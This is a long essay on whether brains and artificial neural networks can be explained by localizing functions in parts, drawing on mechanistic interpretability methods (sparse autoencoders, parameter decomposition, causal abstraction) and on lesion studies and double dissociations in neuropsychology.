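Some philosophers think explanation by parts is the wrong model for many cognitive capacities. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that neuroscientists already explain some phenomena in ways that violate both. The follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the violations to context and global constraints. It argues that mechanists can either keep the definition and accept that it fails for much of biology, or loosen it until almost any causal explanation counts as mechanistic.

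In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston identifies three properties that holists rely on. What a part does may depend on events outside it, on the timing of its interactions with other parts, and on the structure of the whole network. Charles Rathkopf, for example, argues that in large interacting systems the overall pattern explains the behaviour. Researchers have explained how fast a disease spreads by how tightly people cluster and how few steps separate any two of them, without assigning a special job to any person.

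Burnston accepts that complex systems have all three properties, but argues that they refute only a view he calls atomism. An atomist describes what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, then uses these descriptions to explain the whole. Burnston's alternative, contextualism, allows a part's function to change with context. He says a brain is still decomposable if researchers can specify what a part does within a given context, and if different areas have different profiles of functions across contexts.

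His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that textbooks associate with motion. About 94% of its cells respond selectively to both motion and depth. Their activity predicts animals' judgements of both, and researchers can alter those judgements by stimulating the area with small currents. Because the same cells respond to both, splitting MT into a motion area and a depth area would not give each part a single function.

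In a second example, an experiment by Ryan Canolty and colleagues, monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the motor cortex. The same cells contributed to both tasks, but their firing followed the area's background electrical rhythm in different ways, and each pattern recurred whenever the monkey returned to that task. Burnston concludes that the cells serve two functions. The evidence is weaker than for MT, because the experimenters had connected those cells to the cursor. Perhaps the cells did one job, controlling movement, and the equipment sent their output to the cursor.

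Burnston also answers Rathkopf with a study of memory. Participants drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town, then recalled either which shops were close together or the order in which they had visited them. Three brain regions synchronised their rhythms in both tasks, at 1–4 cycles per second when participants recalled distance and 7–10 when they recalled order. The researchers calculated the kinds of network measure that Rathkopf favours, found that the medial temporal lobe was the most central region, and proposed that it coordinates the others. They therefore used network measures to suggest a division of labour, the opposite of what Rathkopf's argument predicts. The coordinating role is still a hypothesis, and Burnston acknowledges that the studies he cites are mostly correlational.

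### When a context-dependent function is empty

Contextualism could become too easy to defend. Suppose researchers record from one area during ten tasks and assign it a different function in each. Their list fits every result, but they can't use it to predict the area's function in an eleventh task. If instead two functions cover all ten tasks, and researchers can tell from the task alone which one applies, they can make a prediction about the eleventh that may turn out wrong.

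For a claim that a brain area's function depends on context to have content, researchers must therefore identify the context without relying on the activity they want to explain. They must also specify which changes of task will alter the function and which will not. Finally, they must predict something new within the context that would not be equally true of neighbouring areas, such as how the area will respond to an unfamiliar stimulus or which errors disrupting it will cause.

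Burnston's account of MT meets much of this standard. He says MT represents depth whether an object is moving or still, so it would count against his account if MT failed to represent the depth of some new kind of moving object. He also wants researchers to show that the functions already attributed to MT cannot explain a result before they add a new one. But he lets them keep revising the list of functions as they explore new contexts, and if the list grows as fast as the number of tasks, the account no longer explains anything.

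Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raise the further difficulty that if something outside a part sets its function, a full explanation has to include that influence, and then whatever influenced it, until the explanation takes in the whole system. Burnston treats whether the explanation can stop sooner as an empirical question, and in some systems it may not be able to. He suggests possible stopping places, such as moments when a brain rhythm weakens and may clear the way for the next task, but accepts that these proposals need more work.

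Even if Burnston is right, he has defended a weaker claim than the localization assumption. Each sub-capacity might have its own part during one task, but the same part might serve several sub-capacities across tasks, as MT does for motion and depth. The sets of parts that realise those sub-capacities would then overlap. We could still decompose the system, but we could not permanently assign each area a single function.

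### Whether neural networks are too complex to explain by parts

A similar dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by finding the internal components responsible for what they do. In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that this approach is probably a mistake because modern networks are complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections. They think researchers should begin with large-scale patterns in a network instead of neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules.

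They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model will leave out the unusual cases that require the model's size, and these are often the cases that matter for safety. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers at Google DeepMind found components involved in one task, but those components accounted for less of the model's performance when the format of the task changed slightly.

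In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that mechanistic explanation is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a brain circuit contains neurons and a neuron contains ion channels, so an explanation in terms of large components is as mechanistic as one in terms of small components. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and suggest that researchers may need to divide a model one way to predict its behaviour and another way to change it.

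A meteorologist who explains rain by fronts and air masses still names parts and describes how they interact, so the comparison with the weather is not an objection to decomposition. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying representations spread across many neurons, and such a representation could itself be a component of a mechanism.

It does not answer the argument from compression, which applies at every level. That argument is strongest against explaining an entire model briefly. An explanation of how a model adds two numbers can leave out all the information about history stored in the model. The size of a system also doesn't determine how long its description must be. Simon observed that a system with many repeated or nearly independent parts has a short description, whereas a system without any such regularity is its own simplest description. Researchers have to find out where a given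 network falls between these two cases.

Weak connections between parts are also little evidence that a system can be divided, since very weak connections were enough to destroy the division in the example of 500 pairs. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, and infer that individual components reveal less than their organisation does. The same result could occur if the remaining layers can do the missing layers' work, in which case the work isn't exclusive to particular layers, but the layers may still make identifiable contributions.

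It is harder to decide which parts to test in a network than in a watch. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that neurons and attention heads often have no clear role of their own, and many researchers suspect superposition, in which each neuron helps represent several things. If neurons turn out not to have separate jobs, another way of dividing the same network might still find parts that do.

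## What may count as a part of a neural network

Neurons, attention heads and layers often have no single function, though they are the obvious parts of a neural network to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many neurons, in brains as well as in artificial networks, respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as do attention heads. It also reports that some representations may span several layers, and that experiments that intervene on a whole layer suggest layers are too coarse a unit.

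Training does little to give each neuron a single function. It adjusts the weights to improve the output, and each layer takes weighted sums of many activations, so a layer can use a pattern spread over fifty neurons as easily as the activity of one. A network may also need to represent more things than it has neurons, in which case some neurons must help represent several.

### Three features in two neurons

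A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers take to represent something. Superposition is the storing of more features than a network has neurons. Suppose that a network has only two neurons with which to register whether a text mentions cats, cars or rain. It can give each topic its own combination of activity:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
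| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph with one axis for each neuron, each topic is a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network reads how strongly a topic is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the topic's number for that neuron and adding the results. For a text about cats alone, the reading is 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other two topics. These two false readings are called interference. Many artificial neurons output zero when their input is negative, a rule known as ReLU, and here that rule removes the interference.

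A text about both cats and cars produces activity of 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and −1 for rain, so the network detects the right topics at half strength. If a text mentions all three, the activity cancels out to zero. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. In a network with thousands of neurons, many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, so any two interfere much less.

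Silencing one neuron gives a confusing picture of this system. Without neuron 1, the network no longer registers cats, and its readings for cars and rain fall to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only cats would conclude that neuron 1 was the cat neuron. Without neuron 2, cats are unaffected, but a text about cars and a text about rain each give readings of 0.25 for both cars and rain, so the network can't distinguish them.

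This network registers rain along one direction rather than in any single neuron, so superposition moves localization from neurons to directions. The directions are not perfectly separate, which makes selectivity a matter of degree. If an experimenter removes all activity along the rain direction, the reading for a text about cats falls from 1 to 0.75. The loss is the square of the interference, so for two directions that interfere by only 0.05 it would be a quarter of one per cent. A practical disadvantage of directions is that researchers cannot list them from the network's design and have to find them.

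### Dividing a network's activity

The most popular approach, according to Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, is to learn a large set of directions from a network's activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the original network on many texts and record its activations, h, at one point.
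2. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero.
3. It rebuilds h by adding up one direction for each entry of z, so the rebuilt version is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the error in the rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z.

Each direction dᵢ is a candidate feature. Researchers look at the texts for which zᵢ is large and try to work out what the texts have in common.

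The penalty in the fourth step makes the autoencoder describe each text with few features, but the original network may not use those features. In the example of cats, cars and rain, an autoencoder with three directions could recover the three topics. It would need two entries of size 1 to describe a text about both cats and cars. An autoencoder with a fourth direction could point it at that combination and need only one entry. This separate "cats and cars" feature would lower the penalty, even though the network represents such texts with the two topics it already has.

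Larger autoencoders also tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for rain might split into features for rain in weather reports, rain in poems and rain in insurance claims. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that, in the extreme, such a method could assign a feature to every example in its training data. They measured splitting in transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but approximate an MLP's output from its input. When they raised the number of available features from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number in use rose almost in proportion.

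How many features researchers find in a network depends partly on how many they set the autoencoder to learn, and Williams and colleagues observe that there is no principled basis for preferring one number. Braun and colleagues, citing experiments by Bussmann and others, concluded in 2025 that such methods appear not to find "canonical units", a single set of units that different analyses would agree on. So if someone locates a sub-capacity in a feature from one autoencoder, a larger autoencoder may have no matching feature.

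These methods also lose information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced the activity of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed only as well as it would have after about 10% of its training. An autoencoder can miss something the model's performance depends on, even if people can easily interpret every feature it finds.

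### Dividing a network's weights

An autoencoder divides activations, which are the results of a network's calculations, but doesn't identify what performs those calculations. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. Braun and colleagues give the example of a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might span many neurons in several layers, but together they would form one component of the network's weights. Removing that component should change only the answers that depend on the fact.

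Their 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components that meet three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little machinery as possible.

The six numbers in the table of cats, cars and rain are also the weights that turn the three topics into the activity of two neurons. We could divide them by neuron, into two columns, or by topic, into three rows. Both divisions are faithful, since the pieces add up to the whole table, and every piece is about equally simple. But the network needs both columns to register rain correctly and only one of the rows, so the division by topic does better on minimality.

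For a larger network, a computer has to search for the components. It begins with a set of candidates and estimates how much each one affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most influential candidates and adjusts them so that the output matches the original. Throughout, it penalises complicated components and any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. Braun and colleagues tried the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, one calculated more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its calculations over several layers. The method recovered these mechanisms with small errors, but it was hard to apply to larger networks.

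Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They also made the criteria stricter, because a useless decomposition could pass a weaker test. For example, someone could invent a separate component for each training text that produces the right output for that text alone, then add one more component to make the sum correct. This decomposition would list the model's answers without showing how the model reaches them. To exclude it, the new method requires that the components a text doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Training includes a search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

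Bushnaq and colleagues divided the model's 24 main weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 were used, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. When they varied the number available from half to four times as many, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and they found no sign of feature splitting. This result is better evidence of structure in the model than the small number of pieces per token, because the method would favour solutions that use few pieces in any network.

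Many of the pieces had recognisable roles that did not follow the boundaries between attention heads. In the second layer, for example, Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces, each spread over several heads, that together direct attention to recent tokens. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Researchers who divided the layer into heads might have assigned this job to the one head that attends most to the previous token, and missed that several heads share a single operation.

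In another test, they altered one piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, and the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces. They acknowledge that they chose this case because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted only to emoticons.

The decomposition leaves out a good deal. When the model ran with only the pieces the method identified as important for each token, its predictions were about as good as the original model's after 12% of its training. A 20-step search for harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces found some that changed the output moderately, and a 320-step search found some that changed it drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete resistance to such searches would be too much to ask, since a search can exploit slight interference from parts that normally have almost no effect, but they do not know how much resistance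 is enough. In some decompositions they also saw signs that one piece was doing two unrelated jobs, the problem the method was meant to solve, and they added a penalty to discourage it.

### Testing what a part carries

Researchers who have a candidate part, whether a neuron, a direction or a piece of the weights, still need to test whether it does the job they assign to it. One exacting standard is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables match parts of the network in such a way that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation, which in simplified notation is

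τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The two sides are equal if changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

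Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it does so by calculating (a + b) + c. To test whether a particular part carries a + b, they run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the state of that part, which should stand for 9. Then they run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the part's state with the recorded one. Normally the output would be 6. If the part carries a + b, the output must now be 9 + 3 = 12.

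An output of 12 is necessary, but it doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Each of the numbers 4, 5 and 6 is 3 more than the number it replaces, so a part that carried any two of them would raise the output from 6 to 12. Running the same test with the state recorded on 10, 20 and 50 separates the possibilities:

| What the part carries | Output with state from 4, 5, 6 | Output with state from 10, 20, 50 |
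|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a only | 9 | 15 |
| b only | 9 | 24 |
| c only | 9 | 53 |
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| a + c | 12 | 62 |
| b + c | 12 | 71 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 80 |

Researchers therefore run many such swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

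Even a perfect score does not establish where the addition happens. A network could have three middle neurons that copy a, b and c, and an output neuron that adds all three at once. If researchers treat the first two middle neurons as one part and swap them together, the network passes every test for (a + b) + c. It also passes every test for a + (b + c) if they swap the last two instead. The test shows what a part supplies to the rest of the network, and supplying two separate numbers leads to the same output as supplying their sum if something adds them later. Researchers could check whether the part has already added the numbers by comparing its state for 4 and 5 with its state for 2 and 7. The two states should be the same if only the sum remains.

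Geiger and colleagues use a task from research on children and animals. It presents two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second and compares the results. In a small network they describe, one neuron is active when the number of the first item in the first pair is larger than that of the second, and another is active when it is smaller. Both are inactive when the items match, so the two neurons together represent whether the first pair matches, though neither does alone.

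In earlier experiments on networks that had learned the task, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that passed the test. They did find parts that passed after they rotated the axes of the graph of activity, so that each new axis was a direction across many neurons. The method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network unchanged and trains the rotation until the swaps give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under intervention does not by itself establish where a network represents each variable. Researchers also have to assign each variable its own block of coordinates, and rotating the axes gives them new coordinates to assign.

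### When the map is too powerful

A rotation is one kind of map between a network's activity and the coordinates in which researchers look for an algorithm's variables. They could also use a map that bends and folds the space of activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

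- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- For every layer and every possible output, some state of the layer produces that output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

The second condition means that a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable of the algorithm from a layer's state, even if the network never computes that variable. After the swap, the map must convert the new value back into a layer state, and the third condition guarantees that it can produce one that leads to the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that researchers think they have found in the network.

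These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models roughly satisfy the second and third in practice. If a network met all five and added three numbers correctly, it would pass the test for (a + b) + c, for a + (b + c) and for any other correct method that fitted into it, so passing would give no reason to prefer one method over another.

Their experiments show that computers can find such maps for some tasks. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs of items. When the maps were rotations, the scores for the algorithm that checks each pair fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the matching variables are easier to find earlier in the network. The fall disappeared with a more complex map, and such maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

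They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Complex maps reached 100% on models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth condition. The ability to pick the right name must have come from the map.

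The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored poorly. For the task with pairs, they also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first item. It scored about 50% with every map they tried, though they suspect a larger map would have done better.

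Researchers who claim that a variable is located in a certain part of a network must therefore state how they limit the map from the network's activity to the variable. The strictest limit lets them choose sets of neurons but not transform the activity. This excludes maps that perform the computation themselves, but it also misses anything that the network stores in directions across neurons.

Many researchers allow linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In the language-model experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. But some networks do not store everything linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can use the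 direction of their activity to record which symbol occurred, and the size of that activity to record the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no nonlinear variable of this kind in a large pretrained language model, so a restriction to linear maps may exclude less in such models.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. In the method taught in school, 27 + 64 requires carrying a 1 and 18 + 11 does not. If some part of the model records whether to carry, inserting that part's state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a part, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that passed this test in many cases.

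The apparent carry variable combined two unrelated directions. Sums that need a carry differed from sums that do not along one direction, and changing the activity along the other raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. The map joined the two directions, so swapping activity along the first also changed activity along the second. When the experimenters removed both directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need them for addition, although other components might have compensated. The experimenters could also make the supposed carry variable change answers by amounts other than ten, which no method of carrying would require. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations can produce the same kind of false match.

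A part may also have to play the same role on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that, on a minimal definition, a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complex, because researchers can still use the map to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested cases. If a child seems to compare pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. Similarly, a part that carries the information that two items match should still do so for items that researchers did not use to find it.

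This requirement would exclude the map that failed on new names, and researchers would not have to decide in advance what form a network's variables take. But it works only if the new inputs differ in the right way. The false carry variable passed on sums that were not in its map's training data, and the researchers who constructed it showed that it was false by examining the directions and removing them. Limiting the map, testing it on new inputs and removing the directions each catch errors that the other two can miss.

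### One correct division or several

Some researchers believe that a network has a correct division into parts, which better methods will eventually reveal. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints", meaning along its natural divisions. On this view, feature splitting is a fault in autoencoders. If one autoencoder finds a feature for rain and a larger one finds three, at least one of them has failed to find the network's own units.

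The toy networks give this view some support, because researchers knew their mechanisms and parameter decomposition recovered them. The steady number of pieces in the small language model also suggests that the method was finding something in the model and not just using whatever capacity it had. But the same evidence could reflect the method's criteria. Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet their criteria strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, and add in a note that readers must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

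Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division, and they compare choosing a division to choosing a level of study in biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. They choose a level based on what they want to explain or change. If the same is true of networks, the two autoencoders may both be right. One gives a coarse description and the other a fine one, and a researcher can choose whichever is more useful.

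This works well when small features fit inside a larger one, as kinds of rain fit inside rain. It is less convincing for the "cats and cars" feature, which cuts across the topics that the network uses and exists only because it shortens the autoencoder's description. Judging divisions by purpose still rules some out. Williams and colleagues want divisions to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a component invented for each training text would fail on new texts.

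Researchers on both sides can therefore use the same tests and may reject most of the same divisions. But if two divisions passed every test equally well, those who believe in one correct division would look for further evidence to decide between them, while Williams and colleagues could accept both.

Whether the localization assumption is true can therefore depend on how the network is divided into parts. If the parts are neurons, the assumption is false of the network that registers cats, cars and rain, because neuron 1 helps register all three. If the parts are directions, each topic has its own direction, apart from the interference. Anyone who claims that a network has a separate part for each sub-capacity has to specify what kind of part they mean.

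## Evidence from damaging and silencing parts of brains

The brain parts that researchers test are usually regions of tissue, because strokes, wounds and surgery destroy tissue region by region. The oldest way to localise a capacity is to see what someone can no longer do after such damage, called a lesion. Broca examined the brain of Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient who could say little except the syllable "tan" but seemed to understand other people. He found damage in the left frontal lobe and located articulate speech in the frontal cortex.

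Broca's inference has two steps, and either can fail. The first is that damage to this area caused the loss of speech. Scans of Leborgne's preserved brain, published in 2007, showed that the damage also extended deep below the surface and into fibres connecting distant areas, so Broca could not tell which of the lost tissue mattered. The second is that an area performs whatever function stops when the area is lost. This does not follow, because the area may only supply something that other areas need to perform the function, just as a car stops without its fuel pipe even though the pipe only carries fuel to the engine.

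### Lashley's rats

The psychologist Karl Lashley worked with rats, so he could choose the location and size of their lesions. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he described removing different amounts of cortex, the brain's outer layer, from different places and then training the rats in mazes. He trained other rats before operating, to see how much they remembered afterwards.

Lashley's rats made more errors the more cortex they had lost, especially in the hardest maze, and the location of the lesion made little difference. He called this effect "mass action", and he called the ability of any remaining part of an area to do the work of the whole "equipotentiality". If different parts of the cortex each carried out a separate step in learning a maze, a small lesion in the right place should have stopped the learning.

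Location did matter in another task, in which rats learned to choose the lit one of two alleys. They lost the habit when Lashley removed the visual cortex, but not when he removed cortex elsewhere. The rats without visual cortex then relearned it at about the normal rate, so other tissue could replace what they had lost. In later experiments, rats without any visual cortex could not learn to tell shapes apart, but those with a small remnant of it could. Lashley's own results therefore suggest some division of labour between areas and a good deal of sharing within them.

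In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter objected that rats find their way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of their own movements. Suppose each of these four senses has its own area of cortex, and a rat makes five extra errors for each sense it loses. Removing one area would add five errors and removing two would add ten, so errors would rise with the amount of cortex removed, wherever it came from, even though each sense had its own area. Lashley replied with experiments on blind rats. Removing their visual cortex still made them worse at mazes, so that area must have had some function besides vision. His largest lesions may also have reached the hippocampus, a structure under the cortex that later researchers found to be important for learning about places.

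Lashley's results are good evidence that no single small area of cortex holds the memory of a maze. They are weaker evidence against localization in general, because "learning a maze" may not be one of the sub-capacities that make up cognition.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, look for patients who have lost one ability and kept another. If a patient does much worse on one task than on another, the two tasks dissociate. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, observed that the case for separate modules in the cortex rests on strong dissociations after damage to small areas.

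A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder. Suppose that reading rare words takes 70% of a shared resource and reading common words takes 30%. A patient with half of the resource left will fail on rare words and manage common ones, though both tasks use the same tissue. But no amount of damage to this resource could produce a patient who reads rare words and fails on common ones. This is why neuropsychologists came to prize the double dissociation, in which one patient is impaired on task A but not task B, and another on B but not A.

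Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a well-known pair of patients with reading problems. KT could read every regular and made-up word that researchers presented, but only 47% of words with irregular spellings. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading, one that looks up familiar words and one that applies rules to turn letters into sounds.

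Even opposite patterns can come from a single resource if the two tasks depend on it in different ways. Suppose task A is easy while plenty of the resource remains but collapses when it runs low, and task B declines gradually:

| | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, with 60% of the resource | 90% | 70% |
| Patient 2, with 20% of the resource | 10% | 40% |

Patient 1 may be better at task A than at task B, and patient 2 better at B than at A, even though patient 1 outperforms patient 2 on both tasks, as we would expect if patient 1 had simply suffered less damage. A stricter test is whether each patient outperforms the other on one task. Differences in the amount of a single resource cannot produce that result if having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. KT and WB pass this test, provided that WB read irregular words about as well as other real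 words.

Passing the stricter test does not establish separate modules. Bullinaria notes that in 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice listed several non-modular systems that could produce double dissociations, including topographic maps. The visual cortex contains such maps, in which neighbouring points in the field of view correspond to neighbouring patches of tissue. Damage to one patch can leave one patient unable to see things on the left, and damage to another patch can leave a second patient unable to see things on the right. The two patients show a double dissociation, and the damaged tissue is in different places, but both patches perform the same kind of processing on different parts of the scene.

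### Farah and the locality assumption

Researchers who infer what a damaged part of the brain used to do from a patient's losses usually assume that the undamaged parts still work as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. One of her three examples concerned patients who know much less about living things than about objects such as tools. If damage has only local effects, the obvious explanation is that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately.

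Farah and James McClelland had offered a different explanation in 1991, using an artificial network that linked names and pictures through 80 units representing meaning. Sixty of these units represented what things look like, and 20 represented what they do or are used for. The network learned ten living and ten nonliving things. On average, a living thing had 16.1 visual features and 2.1 functional ones, while a nonliving thing had 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional. The network had no group of units reserved for living things.

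When Farah and McClelland damaged the visual units in their network, it did worse on living things, because it represented them mostly by their appearance. It also lost functional knowledge of living things, though the functional units were undamaged. A tester who relied on the locality assumption would have concluded that the damage had hit a store of both visual and functional knowledge about living things.

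The functional units failed because the units for one concept support one another. As a simplified illustration, suppose a unit stays active only if at least ten other units for the same concept are active. If an animal has 16 visual and 2 functional units, each functional unit has 17 others supporting it. If a tool has 10 visual and 6 functional units, each functional unit has 15. Removing half of the visual units reduces this support to 9 units for the animal, whose functional units become inactive, and to 10 for the tool, whose functional units stay active.

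Another of Farah's examples concerns attention. Some patients with damage to one parietal lobe, near the top and back of the brain, are slow to notice something on the opposite side of the scene if a cue has first drawn their attention to the same side as the damage. Farah and others reproduced this slowness in a network that had no mechanism for disengaging attention. The network had units for each side, which competed for attention. When one side's units were damaged, they took longer to overcome the other side's units if those had a head start. So the patients' slowness, which seems to show that the parietal lobe contains a disengaging mechanism, could arise without one.

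Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, replied that Farah's treatment was not rigorous enough to evaluate her claims. They asked exactly how her networks violated locality, without saying that she was wrong. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, disagreed with her about which assumption such networks challenge.

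Part of the difficulty is that "working as before" can mean two things. In the simplified example, an undamaged functional unit follows the same rule before and after the damage. It stays active if it has ten supporters, and only its input has changed. The network therefore satisfies locality if locality means that undamaged parts keep the same rules, but not if it means that they keep contributing the same thing to the task. Neuropsychologists need the second meaning when they infer what a damaged part did from the difference between a patient's performance and normal performance.

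### A double dissociation without matching modules

Farah's networks undermine one way of interpreting deficits. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged the double dissociation itself. Two patients, CAV and PW, had shown opposite problems with abstract words, such as "truth", and concrete ones, such as "table". CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%. Because each patient did better than the other on one type of word, a difference in the amount of a single resource would not explain the pattern.

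Plaut analysed a network from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993). As Bullinaria describes it, the network had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with groups of ten units between or beside them. It learned to read 40 words. Signals from the letter units first produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and then a loop of "clean-up" units pulled this towards the exact meaning.

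In Plaut and Shallice's network, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. The *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the richer patterns of concrete words made better use of the clean-up loop and so depended less on the direct connections from the letters. Removing direct connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections in the loop mainly impaired concrete words. Both types of word used the whole network, although by the usual reasoning these results would be evidence of a separate module for each type.

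Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged places did contribute differently to reading, so inferring some difference between them would have been correct. One produced a rough meaning and the other cleaned it up, so it would be a mistake to call them the abstract-word part and the concrete-word part. Plaut's network is therefore a good counterexample to inferring a particular list of sub-capacities from two patients, but it does not show that a system without any division of labour can produce the same pattern.

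Bullinaria and Nick Chater had tested this last possibility in 1995 with networks that spread their processing over many units. In one later version, a network with 100 units in its middle layer learned some items that followed a regular rule and some that did not. The regular items reinforced one another during training, so the network learned them sooner and kept them longer as Bullinaria damaged it. The damage always produced a single dissociation in favour of the regular items. Double dissociations appeared in very small networks but disappeared in larger ones. When a network has few units, each unit may do so much of the processing that it acts as a module.

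However, Bullinaria found that training a network more often on irregular items could make them more resistant to damage than rare regular items, and that damage could then produce strong double dissociations between the two groups. A researcher who overlooked how common the words were could mistake this for evidence of separate systems for regular and irregular words.

Selection can also create apparent double dissociations. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) describe a network with a single mechanism. Its results after damage varied along a bell curve, and those at the two extremes looked like double dissociations. Neuropsychologists tend to publish reports of their most striking patients, so they need to know how many less striking ones they passed over. The same pair of cases is weaker evidence if it came from a large clinic than if it came from a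 sample of ten patients.

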